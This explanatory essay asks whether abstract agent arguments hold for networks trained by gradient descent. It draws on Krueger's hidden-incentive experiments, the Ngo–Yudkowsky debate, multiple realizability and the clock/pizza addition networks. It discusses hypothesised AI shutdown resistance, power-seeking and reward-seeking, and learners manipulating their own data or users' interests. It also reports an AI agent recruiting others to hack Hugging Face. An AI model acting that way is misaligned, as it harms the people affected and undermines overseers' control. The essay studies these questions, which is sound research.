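# Whether abstract arguments about agents apply to systems built by gradient descent

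## Which abstract arguments are at issue, and why might they fail for a trained network?

Many predictions about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) start from the idea of an agent, a system that behaves as it does because it selects actions for their expected results. Writers on AI safety have concluded from this description alone that a capable enough agent will gather resources, resist shutdown and act consistently on its preferences, whatever its goal and whatever it is made of. The leading AI systems are neural networks trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes a network's parameters in small steps that reduce a measured error or raise a measured reward. Gradient descent reaches some solutions far more easily than others, so researchers dispute whether conclusions about agents in general apply to the networks it produces.

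In 2019 the machine-learning researcher David Krueger described a simple case involving a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories and that developers usually judge by its accuracy. Some inputs are ambiguous, so even the best possible classifier makes mistakes on them. But if every future input belonged to one category, the classifier could reach 100% accuracy by always naming that category. An agent that wanted accuracy, and had some influence over its future data, would prefer to change its inputs in this way. Yet in Krueger's experience ordinary supervised learners, which train on examples with the right answers attached, do not pursue such a strategy even when they have the opportunity, and the way they learn explains why.

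### How a language model is made

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Large language models have billions of them. A language model takes in text, split into words or parts of words, and outputs a probability for each word that could come next. The parameters start out random, so the predictions are useless at first.

The first stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Suppose the text is "the cat sat on the mat" and the model, given the first five words, assigns "mat" a probability of 0.20. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of that probability, here about 1.61. A procedure called backpropagation then works out, for every parameter, how much the error would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly. The list of these numbers is the gradient. Training moves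 each parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the error:

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the set of all parameters, L is the error, ∇L is its gradient, and η is the step size, or learning rate. After one step, the probability of "mat" might be 0.21 and the error about 1.56. Developers repeat this step over enormous amounts of text.

A pretrained model continues text and may not do what a user asks, so developers usually train it further on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning (RL). In RL the model produces outputs, a grader scores them, and training changes the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that checks a result. Researchers often call the model at this stage a policy, meaning the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. REINFORCE, one of the simplest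 RL methods, raises the log-probability of each sampled output in proportion to its score.

Developers want both stages to produce abilities that extend beyond the training examples. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in an interview that language models began to generalize when developers trained them on a broad sample of the internet, and that he expects the same from RL as it spreads from mathematics competitions to code and many other tasks. A commenter quotes the interview in the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026).

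In both stages, training makes small changes to the network's parameters based on an error or a score, and nobody writes a goal into the network. The gradient in supervised learning treats the data as given. If a prediction by Krueger's classifier today alters tomorrow's data, the gradient calculation leaves out that influence, so no parameter changes because of it. By contrast, when RL gives a score at the end of a long task, training also credits earlier actions, including any that made the later part of the task easier.

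### Changing the training loop

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, turned the classifier example into an experiment. They say that an incentive is present when some behaviour would improve performance, and hidden when the learner behaves as if the incentive were absent. They asked whether changing the learning algorithm, but not the performance measure, could make a learner start acting on a hidden incentive.

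The first test is a prediction problem with two target numbers that each average zero, so zero is the best prediction for both at the current step. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops varying at the next step and becomes trivial to predict. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the variance of the first number from the error at the next step, so it lowers the total error whenever that variance is larger than 0.25. The gradient for the second prediction still points back toward zero, on average, at every step, because it reflects the added error now but not the later reduction.

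The second test uses RL. The learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Each defection gains half a point now and costs a full point in the next round. A learner that always cooperates therefore averages 0, while one that always defects averages −1/2. The researchers set the algorithm to count only the immediate reward, so the intended behaviour is to defect.

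Plain gradient-based learners behaved as intended in both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often gave up performance now for an easier situation later, even though the researchers had not changed the error measure or the rewards.

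The outer loop may work partly by judging learners over a longer period, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the effect appeared even when the outer loop acted after every step. Krueger and colleagues proposed a second mechanism, in which a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it is already collecting the benefit and the outer loop copies it for its high score. To separate the two explanations, they tested each alone. An outer loop that used REINFORCE on the total reward over several steps produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth, produced cooperation without an outer loop. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, although it too counted only immediate reward.

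These are tiny systems, and the policy in the second test has a single parameter. The researchers also tried a small simulated news recommender, in which showing an article raises users' interest in its topic and affects which users return. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate and shifted the users' interests and the mix of users faster. Only learners with accuracy above 60% caused this extra shift; less accurate ones caused less shift than the plain recommender did. Rotating the learners among copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier sacrifice, had worked well in the two simple tests but did not work here.

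The abstract argument that a learner will adopt a behaviour because it would score better failed for plain gradient descent, but often succeeded once a process was comparing whole learners by their results. Developers of large models also compare training runs and keep the better ones, but with far fewer candidates and rounds than in the experiment. It is unclear how much of the effect remains at that smaller scale.

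### The arguments at issue

Krueger called the general idea behind such predictions convergent rationality. It is the thesis that as AI systems become more capable, they tend to become more like agents that choose actions for their consequences, even if nobody designed them that way. A strong version implies that a supervised learner with enough capacity and enough pressure to perform would eventually tamper with its data.

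Krueger suspected that the strong version is false. He compared self-improvement to counting up from zero, which never reaches infinity, and suggested that a system that keeps improving itself may likewise never cross certain limits on its own rationality. He thought random variation and evolution-like pressure might carry a system across limits that self-improvement would not, and population-based training did roughly this a year later. He also took seriously the idea that, for a complicated enough task, the simplest solution training can find is a network containing a goal-pursuing process.

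People may also build agents on purpose. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah disputes the claim that intelligence by itself implies goals, but not the separate claim that humans are especially likely to build systems that have goals. Krueger regarded the deliberate building of agents as the larger source of risk. Doubts about convergent rationality are therefore no reason to expect a future without artificial agents, though they do affect what we can infer about a particular network from its capability.

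Four more specific arguments have drawn most of the attention.

The oldest argument concerns rational choice. An agent with inconsistent preferences, such as one that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards. Preferences that satisfy a short list of axioms are called coherent, and theorems show that having them amounts to maximizing expected utility, meaning picking the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by probability. Advocates conclude that advanced AI will behave as an expected utility maximizer, since anything else would waste its resources.

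A related argument about power is called instrumental convergence. Money, computing resources and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals would seek them. This implies that an AI system could come into conflict with people without having a hostile goal.

Another argument relies on counting. Many different goals would lead a network to behave well throughout its training, but its developers would endorse only a few of them. If training produces one of these goals, it will probably be a bad one. This conclusion depends heavily on inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to reach some of the solutions that fit its data rather than others.

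The last argument is that training on reward should produce reward-seeking, where a model chooses outputs because it expects its grader to score them highly. The reasoning is that RL makes high-scoring outputs more likely, and a model that deliberately aims for a high score should score at least as well as one that tries to do the task as its developers intended.

The steps in these arguments fall into three kinds, according to what would make them true. Mathematical claims, such as the theorem about expected utility, hold of anything that meets their premises, though whether a given network meets them is a separate question. Selection claims hold because competition, evolution or training pushes systems toward an outcome. In Krueger's experiment, whether one such claim held depended on the kind of selection. Mechanism claims hold only if the system has a certain internal organization, such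 as a part that represents goals and a part that searches for plans to reach them. Most of the famous conclusions combine more than one kind of claim, so proving the mathematical step does not establish the others.

### Ngo and Yudkowsky on messiness

In September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, who both think that advanced AI could be very dangerous, argued at length about how far to trust this style of reasoning. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had developed much of it. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI and is now an independent researcher, doubted that it supported as much confidence as Yudkowsky placed in it. They kept returning to "consequentialism", by which they meant choosing actions or plans for their predicted results.

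Ngo pointed out that the language model GPT-3 could do a range of reasoning tasks without being much of an agent. He thought it plausible that AI could come to understand the world better than humans do while remaining less agentic. Humans evolved in environments where they had to act all day to survive, he noted, but AI systems need not be trained in such environments. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can train a system to be excellent at driving red cars but unable to drive blue ones, because gradient descent finds such similar patterns for both tasks. He believed that solving hard intellectual problems and pursuing real-world outcomes overlap in a similar way. He thought GPT-3 relied on a vast number of memorized shallow patterns, and he suspected that making such models bigger would not by itself produce general intelligence.

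The argument about abstraction itself came nine days later, during a discussion of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves AI technology, the improved system does so again, and capabilities climb rapidly. Yudkowsky had debated this in 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to need separate training for many specific domains. Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that events had followed a course that Yudkowsky's side of that debate did not emphasize. Deep learning produced powerful and fairly general systems from large networks and a lot of computation, while humans still did the research.

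Ngo thought Yudkowsky's early writing had put too much weight on one powerful abstraction and too little on how such abstractions get messier in the real world. Yudkowsky called this a truism that doesn't help anyone forecast unless it implies a direction in which the messiness will change the outcome. Ngo thought it does imply one, which is that the abstraction will be less applicable.

Yudkowsky said that good abstractions still apply in a messy world, though with some complications. He thought his mistake was making a correct argument about the wrong subject matter. He compared it to a start-up that worries about serving a million users but fails because it cannot hire enough programmers to build its product, even though its theory of scaling was not wrong. Large-scale training had produced powerful capabilities before self-improvement could, he said, and his claims about self-improvement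 remained unrefuted. He added that he had always meant those claims to describe how AI would advance once it was already far along, not how it would first reach human level.

Ngo replied that anyone who uses an abstraction to forecast also assumes that nothing else will break it or make it much less relevant. If that assumption is stated as a premise, an argument that was correct but about the wrong subject becomes incorrect, because the premise is false. Yudkowsky accepted this and said that such premises should be made explicit. But he saw no reason to expect the next surprise to undermine consequentialism in particular, and he compared counting on a specific helpful surprise to counting on a lottery win.

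Ngo seems right about forecasts, and the classifier shows why. A pure accuracy-maximizer would alter its data. Forecasting that a supervised learner will do so also requires the premise that training produces something close to a pure accuracy-maximizer, and that premise was false for plain gradient descent. Yudkowsky's point still holds in a narrower form. General talk of messiness would not have helped anyone predict that population-based training brings the behaviour back, but examining what the outer loop selects for might have.

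### The demand for advance predictions

Ngo also objected that a theory making such strong claims about future machines should already have made some successful predictions that people can check, and he asked for examples from expected utility theory. Yudkowsky replied that the theory's predictions are everywhere but look too obvious to impress anyone. It predicts that people want some things more than others, think some outcomes are more likely than others, and combine the two when they choose. For example, if a regulation closes off one way of making money, people look for a way around it. He also said that general optimization had only two major cases to learn from, natural selection and humans. Ngo found this made the theory's lack of successful new predictions about those two cases more troubling.

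Yudkowsky made one prediction about neural networks. He said that a large network trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to assign weights to outcomes and to possible paths through time, and will roughly multiply those weights to divide limited resources among competing plans. This is a claim about the network's internal mechanism, so researchers can look for evidence of it inside trained models.

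In follow-up comments included in the record of a later discussion between Shah and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky said that Ngo was holding expected utility to the wrong standard. He compared it to calculus, which nobody expects to predict the planets' motions, rather than to Newton's theory of gravity, which needed support from observation. He said the proper question was how we know that a particular real thing is close to the abstraction. Ngo replied that we must first ask whether the abstraction is defined well enough to predict anything. He wanted advance predictions mainly to tell precise concepts from evocative metaphors, and said George Soros's theory of reflexivity had not passed that test for him.

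In the same record, Shah tries to trace the disagreement to different expectations about how AI will develop. He expected the shallow heuristics inside trained networks to become gradually less shallow until they add up to the kind of planning that worries Yudkowsky. He thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change between a large collection of heuristics and real planning. If Shah is right, tests on today's models provide a good deal of evidence about later ones, but they may provide little if the change is sharp.

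### What has happened since

Some forecasts from 2021 can now be checked, but AI's success at mathematics favours neither Ngo nor Yudkowsky, because both had allowed for it. Ngo expected AI to become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of research while still falling well short of general intelligence. He admitted that his view of deep learning was partly hindsight, since he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT models appeared. Yudkowsky commented that he would not be surprised if an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, before any catastrophe.

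Ngo's example of a capable system with little agency, GPT-3, is more clearly out of date. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, reports that the length of software tasks that AI systems complete about half the time has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, reaching about sixteen hours in May 2026. It also describes an incident in July 2026 in which an AI agent gave hundreds of others the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face, and they took it up. AI systems could predict text before they could act as agents, and they gained agency with further training, so GPT-3's passivity was little evidence of how its successors would behave. The overview notes, though, that task length measures behaviour and doesn't establish what a goal or a belief is inside the system.

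Recursive self-improvement, the original point of dispute, is closer but has not quite arrived. Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) forecast in February that the leading laboratories would automate large parts of their research during the year. In May, Clark's *Automating AI Research* (2026) described engineers and researchers handing over larger and larger pieces of their work. Der Spiegel (2026) quoted Anthropic's statement that self-improving systems did not yet exist but "could arrive before most institutions are prepared." This record equally supports Yudkowsky's claim that his old argument was about a later stage and Ngo's claim that it was a poor guide to the stages before it. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, which reviews a list of Yudkowsky's claims from 2022, observes that he expected many problems to appear at a sharp jump in capabilities,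 and that this jump had not come even though AI was heavily used in AI research. A critic in the discussion of that essay replied that humans were still slowing the process, so nobody should have expected the jump yet.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) still argue, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that sufficiently intelligent AI systems will develop persistent goals only loosely related to what their developers trained them for. According to AI Frontiers' summary of the book, they hold that developers can shape outward behaviour in training but will almost certainly fail to instil inner drives that stay safe outside it, and that the resulting preferences may be as hard to foresee as the peacock's tail. On this view, the details of training strongly affect what the goals are, but the claim that the systems will have persistent goals at all still rests on the general argument about intelligence.

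Ngo still pursues abstract theories of agency. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform* he writes that the principles of agency are the same at every scale, so evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on AI. He has been looking for a theory that treats an agent as a coalition of smaller agents. In such a theory, the details that expected utility theory leaves out as mess would be clues to what expected utility theory is missing.

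A third position depends on what training makes easy. In *Dialogue*, a conversation about whether AI systems can learn what goodness is, the researcher known as davidad says that strategic ability can in principle exist without moral ability. But he now believes that the most efficient way to get strategic ability in practice involves learning nearly all human concepts, including moral ones. If so, the abstract argument would be correct about which minds are possible but misleading about which ones gradient descent tends to produce.

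## If a mind can be built from many materials, can we ignore how it is built?

Anyone who reasons about agents in general assumes that the same kind of mind could exist in very different physical systems. Philosophers call this thesis multiple realizability, and each structure that could implement the mind a realizer. Since the 1960s they have disputed whether the thesis is true, and whether it would allow scientists to study the mind while ignoring the brain.

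### Putnam, Fodor and the independence of psychology

In the 1950s several philosophers proposed that every kind of mental state is identical to some kind of brain state, much as water is identical to H2O. Hilary Putnam pointed out in *The Nature of Mental States* (1967) that if pain is a brain state, the same physical-chemical state must occur in mammals, reptiles and octopuses whenever they are in pain, and no creature incapable of pain could have it. Since the proposal covered all mental states, it would fail if humans and octopuses shared even one that had a different physical basis in each.

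Putnam suggested that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. On this view, pain is whatever state is caused by bodily damage and causes crying out, care of the injury and a wish for relief. Many mechanisms could play that role, just as many machines can run the same program.

The argument is valid, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* notes, so critics have to attack its premise or the further conclusions people draw from it. The entry also distinguishes realizability from realization. If some other system could be in pain, that is enough to rule out an identity between pain and a brain state. A prediction about an existing system needs more, because even if silicon could support a mind like ours, a particular silicon system might not have one.

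Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974 to what he called the special sciences, such as psychology and economics. He accepted that every individual event is a physical event. But he argued that reducing psychology to physics would require matching each psychological category with a physical category that appears in physical laws. If pain is realized by one physical state in humans, another in octopuses, and so on, its physical counterpart is a long list of states joined by "or." Such a list doesn't appear in any law of physics, so psychology keeps its own categories and laws.

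The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn gave an example of what a purely physical account would miss. An American sees a car crash, runs to a telephone and dials 9 and then 1. Anyone who knows the emergency number can predict the next digit. A physiological account could trace how this person's nerves and muscles produce the movement, but it would not cover another witness who learned the number differently and dials with the other hand. Predictions about agents in general have the same appeal because they are meant to hold for any agent, however it is built.

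### Kim's jade and Shapiro's corkscrews

In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, Jaegwon Kim (1992) granted that mental states have many realizers but drew nearly the opposite conclusion from Fodor's. His example was jade, a name for two minerals with different structures, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose geologists have examined millions of pieces of jade and found them all green, then discover from their records that every piece was jadeite. "All jade is green" had looked like a well-supported law, but the geologists have excellent evidence only that jadeite is green and none about nephrite.

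Kim thought that pain might be like jade, which is one name for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety in humans because of how human brains are wired, that gives us no reason to expect the same of Martians with different wiring. Psychology would then split into a science of human minds, a science of reptile minds and so on, with no general science covering them all. The same reasoning applies to the argument between Ngo and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's two cases of general optimization are natural selection and humans. If trained networks differ from both as nephrite differs from jadeite, then neither case tells us much about trained networks.

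In 2000 Lawrence Shapiro turned a similar worry into a dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Either there is really only one realization, or there are several with little in common. Two realizations are different in an interesting sense only if they differ in ways that matter to the function. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one do not, because the metal does not affect how they remove corks. But if the realizations do differ in this way, few laws will cover them all, and those few will be "numbingly dull", such as the law that both camera eyes and compound eyes enable an animal to see.

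In *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences* (2001), Alex Rosenberg replied that evolution makes relevant differences in structure very likely. Natural selection acts on effects, so it cannot favor one of two structures that have the same effects. Biologists once thought all genes were made of DNA. They then found viruses that use RNA, and later prions, proteins that pass on their shape without any nucleic acid. Rosenberg expected that a new way to carry out almost any function would eventually evolve.

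A grader that scores only a network's outputs takes no account of the network's internal structure. That structure still affects training, because the gradient depends on the network's current parameters. Two networks that give identical outputs can therefore receive different updates and develop differently.

### When a prediction carries over

Ned Block gave the most useful answer to Kim in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (1996). He argued that the physical states that can realize the same mental state need not be as different from each other as Kim supposed.

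Systems made of different materials can still be alike, for two reasons. One is that the laws of nature limit how things can be built. Block called this the Disney Principle, because teacups think and talk only in cartoons. The other is that natural selection, learning and deliberate design push different systems toward the same functions. Pens come in many materials, but none of them dissolves in ink, because people design pens to write. Selection alone would produce only shallow similarities, since it favours any eye that works. But few materials let light through without destroying the information in it, and there are few ways to direct that light onto a sensitive surface. Because of these limits, eyes that evolved separately can be alike in ways that nothing directly selected for.

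Block then separated two sorts of property. Some are quirks of a particular realizer. Pilots in unpressurized planes during the Second World War felt old dental pains again when their sinuses expanded, and some people who have lost a hand feel it being touched when something touches their cheek, because the brain areas for the hand and the cheek are next to each other. We have little reason to expect either effect in a creature that is built differently.

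Other properties come from the problem the system has to solve. The psychologist Roger Shepard studied how readily people and animals treat a new stimulus like a familiar one. He found that the probability of doing so falls exponentially with the distance between the two stimuli in an abstract similarity space, both for pigeons judging colours and for people judging Morse code. Shepard also showed that a good engineer would build in this curve, given a few simple assumptions about the creature's needs and environment. Block would therefore expect the same curve in the next evolved creature, and even in an all-purpose artificial one.

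On Block's account, observations of one system support a prediction about another to the extent that both face the constraint that produces the property in question. To apply an abstract argument to a trained network, we have to name that constraint and check that it acts on the network. In the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, for example, population-based training put a pressure on the learners that plain gradient descent did not.

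Block also warned that it is easy to invent constraints. For example, someone running from a bear on a sprained ankle would do better not to be distracted by pain, even though it seems obvious that evolution would make pain distracting so that animals attend to their injuries. He thought that for most traits, nobody knows whether evolution selected them or produced them as by-products. The same caution applies to claims about what training "must" favour, unless an experiment has varied the training pressure and measured the result.

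### Independence of kinds and independence of method

Many people concluded from Putnam and Fodor that if the mind is like software, psychologists don't need to study the hardware. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale replied in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1997, expanded into a journal article in 1999) that brain science has not worked this way. Korbinian Brodmann's 1909 map of the brain's surface, which researchers still use, divides the human cortex into 47 areas. He studied 55 species and gave matching areas the same number in each.

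The study of the brain has also changed theories of the mind. In the early 1980s Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin used the effects of brain damage in monkeys to separate two routes for visual information, one for what an object is and one for where it is. Bechtel and Mundale think nobody would have proposed this division from behaviour alone. It proved too simple when other researchers, also studying anatomy, distinguished 32 visual areas in macaques with many connections between the routes.

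Bechtel and Mundale also argue that multiple realizability seems obvious because philosophers describe mental states coarsely and brain states finely. At a coarse grain, a human and an octopus are both hungry, and both have brain activity that drives them to seek food. At a fine grain, their brains differ, but so do the foods they want and the ways they look for them. Bechtel and Mundale argue that most of the supposed cases of multiple realizability disappear if we describe mental states and brain states at the same grain.

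Humans and monkeys inherited their brains from common ancestors, which weakens their evidence. *Testing Multiple Realizability*, a reply to the 1999 article, argues that only traits which evolved independently can test the thesis. The same problem applies to today's language models. Most of them share a basic design, the transformer, and learn from much the same text, so a similarity between two of them may only reflect their common origin.

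In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024), Sam McGrath and Jacob Russin separate two claims that both sides had tended to conflate. The first, ontological autonomy, is that mental categories are not identical to categories of brain state. The second, methodological autonomy, is that researchers can and must study the mind without studying the brain. They accept that multiple realizability supports the first claim but argue that the second does not follow.

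Their example is chess. People can play with plastic pieces, with coconuts on a beach or on a screen, so a piece's shape isn't what makes it a pawn. Someone who already knows the rules can study strategy and ignore what the pieces are made of. But someone who has to work out the rules by watching can use the shapes as evidence. In a plastic set, the pieces in the front row all have the same size and shape, which strongly suggests that they all move in the same way. This clue is useful even though a set of coconuts might lack it.

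Researchers studying a trained network are in the onlooker's position, because nobody wrote down the rules it follows. McGrath and Russin use the point against Fodor and Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that neural networks were at best implementations of a symbolic system and so of no interest to psychologists. The point counts equally against the inference that, because agents can be made of anything, we can learn how a particular artificial agent will behave without looking inside it.

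### Two ways to add on a clock

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro argue in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization* (2023) that much of the appeal of multiple realizability comes from the comparison with computers. They object that something is not a computer just because it can be described computationally. We could describe digestion as a function from undigested food to digested food, but stomachs do not compute. This objection does not apply to neural networks, which do compute, but it is still uncertain whether two networks that learn the same task compute it in the same way.

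*The Clock and the Pizza*, by Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu and colleagues (2023), examined this for modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2. Their networks did the same with 59 numbers instead of 12. Neel Nanda and colleagues had earlier found that a small transformer solves the task by placing the numbers around a circle and adding angles.

On a 12-hour dial each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The network stores each number as a point, given by the cosine and sine of its angle:

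8 → (−0.50, −0.87)  6 → (−1, 0)

It then combines them with the standard formulas for the sum of two angles:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.50 − 0 = 0.50

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = 0.87 + 0 = 0.87

The point (0.50, 0.87) is at 60°, which is the position of 2 on the dial. Each possible answer's score is the cosine of the angle between it and this point. So 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score about 0.87, and 8, directly opposite, scores −1. Zhong and colleagues call this the clock algorithm.

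The pizza algorithm starts with the same circle but averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average of the points for 8 and 6 is (−0.75, −0.43), which is on the line through the centre from 30° to 210°. Other pairs that add up to 2, such as 1 + 1 and 3 + 11, also have their midpoints on this line, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

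Unlike the clock, this method gives lower scores as the two inputs get farther apart on the circle, because it multiplies the clock's score for each answer by |cos((A − B)/2)|. For 8 + 6, the right answer scores 0.87. For 8 + 2, whose inputs are directly opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre of the circle and every answer scores zero. The networks therefore use several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so that inputs far apart on one are closer on another. When the researchers left a pizza network only one of its circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it reached 91.4%, while a clock network limited in the same way still got everything right.

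A small change in design caused the difference. Transformers have a component called attention, which adjusts how much information flows from one part of the input to another. The clock method needs multiplication, which a network can do with attention. Zhong and colleagues held attention constant in some networks, and these learned the pizza method, which needs only absolute values. As the researchers varied the networks' width and the strength of attention, the method the networks learned changed abruptly. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza method in parallel, and others didn't use circles.

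| | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Places the numbers on circles | Yes | Yes |
| Right answer scores highest | Yes | Yes, unless the inputs are opposite each other |
| Score depends on the distance between the inputs | No | Yes |
| Operation it needs | Multiplication | Absolute value |

Anything that follows from the rules of modular addition is true of both networks as long as they answer correctly. For example, swapping the two inputs never changes the answer. But a claim about mechanism, such as that the network multiplies its inputs, can be true of one and false of the other. So can a prediction about which sums will fail if someone damages the network. In James Woodward's terms, the algorithm is conditionally irrelevant to the answer, because it makes no further difference once we know that the network adds correctly. It is still relevant to how the network breaks down.

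Gavin McCracken, Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one method, related to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us replace a hard sum with several easier ones. To find 8 + 6 on a 12-hour clock, we can divide each number by 3 and add the remainders, which gives 2 + 0 = 2. Doing the same with 4 gives 0 + 2 = 2. The answer is 2, the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 in both cases. The networks use a looser method that also works when the clock has a prime number of hours, such as 59. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of numbers close together on that group's own circle, and the right answer is the one number that all the sets share.

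McCracken and colleagues proved that, if the neurons follow wave patterns of this kind, the number of different circles a network needs to separate right answers clearly from wrong ones grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They trained networks of one to four layers, including clocks and pizzas, and the number of circles grew as predicted except in the simplest networks, which had one layer and no learned placement of the inputs. Those used about half as many circles as there are numbers. A network can get the right answers with a single circle, but it then scores them barely above the wrong ones, and training rarely produced such networks.

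This result fits Block's account well. There is a mathematical limit on how networks can get clear answers with few circles, and training pushes them toward clear answers, so networks with different mechanisms share a feature that nobody designed. The logarithmic rule is not trivial, which counts against Shapiro's claim that truly different realizers share only trivial laws. He could reply that clocks and pizzas are therefore a single realization. That would be reasonable for counting circles, but not for predicting which sums a network will get wrong.

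### Do large networks converge?

Large models may have less freedom in how they represent data than networks that only add numbers. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models improve, their internal representations become more alike, even across different designs and types of data, because all of them approximate the same underlying world. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes their test, which measures whether two models place the same items close together. For example, a researcher can give pictures to an image model and their captions to a language model, find each item's nearest neighbours inside each model, and count how many match.

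If the hypothesis is right, the structure of the world constrains every capable model, in Block's sense of a constraint. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says researchers do not agree on what the models are converging to.

In February 2026, Gröger and colleagues argued in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that similarity scores can rise with model size for reasons unrelated to what the models have learned, partly because a model with more layers offers more chances to find a good match. Their correction compares each score with the scores that arise when the items are paired at random. With this correction, according to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), measures of overall similarity largely stopped rising with model size. Larger models still increasingly matched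 on which items are nearest neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

In October, Dai Shi, Andi Han and colleagues replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that the correction may have removed a real trend. Applying it to the best match among many layers can by itself make the rise in overall similarity disappear, so they consider it an open question whether the rise is real. They also found that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of similarity appear reliably when researchers retrain a model from scratch.

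Part of the dispute is about what should count as the same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that almost any two models match on a small sample if the standard is loose enough, while models of different sizes generally cannot meet a standard that requires equal distances. Bechtel and Mundale made much the same complaint about comparing humans with octopuses.

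*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a result that is harder to explain under the hypothesis. On a common similarity scale from 0 to 1, language models with random parameters scored 0.864, while trained ones scored 0.612. Much of the similarity between models could therefore come from their shared design, as the similarity between human and monkey brains comes from shared ancestry. This is not conclusive, because training could erase one resemblance and create another. But the study also found that the trained models, which had 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, were most alike in how they processed their inputs, and that the similarity did not extend to the later steps that turn the inputs into a decision. The similarity was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed.

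*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related philosophical objection. Some of the measured agreement may be chance correlation, and to show that a model really represents something, researchers would have to show what the representation does in the whole system. In the adding networks, for example, clocks and pizzas both place numbers on circles, so a comparison at that stage would find them nearly identical, even though they then use the circles differently.

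The evidence for shared neighbourhoods somewhat supports davidad's suggestion that capable systems will learn most human concepts. It is much weaker evidence about how they will use those concepts, and predictions about goals and power-seeking depend on that use.

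## When can an explanation leave out the details of a system?

The difference between the clock and pizza networks matters for predicting how they fail, but not for predicting their correct answers. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neuroscientist David Marr each made a well-known proposal about when such details matter in general. The two proposals are easiest to compare by applying both to the same machine.

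### Three ways to predict a chess program

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three "stances" that a chess computer's opponent could take to predict its moves. From the physical stance, the opponent applies the laws of nature to the machine's circuits, which would work in principle but involves far too many variables. From the design stance, the opponent reads the program and works out what its instructions will produce, assuming that every part works. From the intentional stance, the opponent ignores the program, treats the machine as having the goal of winning and some information about the board, and works out the most rational move. This prediction assumes that the parts work and that the design is close to the best possible.

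A simple chess program might look three moves ahead, counting each side's turn as one move. It scores the pieces at the end of each line of play, with 9 points for a queen and 3 for a knight, and picks the move that leads to the best score. Suppose its opponent leaves a knight where the program's queen can take it. After the capture, the opponent can trap the queen and take it on the fourth move, so taking the knight wins 3 points and then loses 9. We would expect a good player to leave the knight alone if we took the intentional stance, but we can see from the design stance that the program will take it, because its search stops one move before the queen is lost.

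A bug can force us to use a more detailed explanation. Suppose the programmer typed 0.9 instead of 9 for the queen's value. Anyone who knows only the intended design will expect the program to protect its queen, but it will trade the queen for a pawn. To predict that, we have to read the code. If an overheating memory chip corrupts the scores during a game, we can't predict the moves from the code either, and we need physical facts about the chip. Dennett pointed out that people change stance with their job. The opponent takes the intentional stance, the redesigner takes the design stance, and the repairman takes the physical stance.

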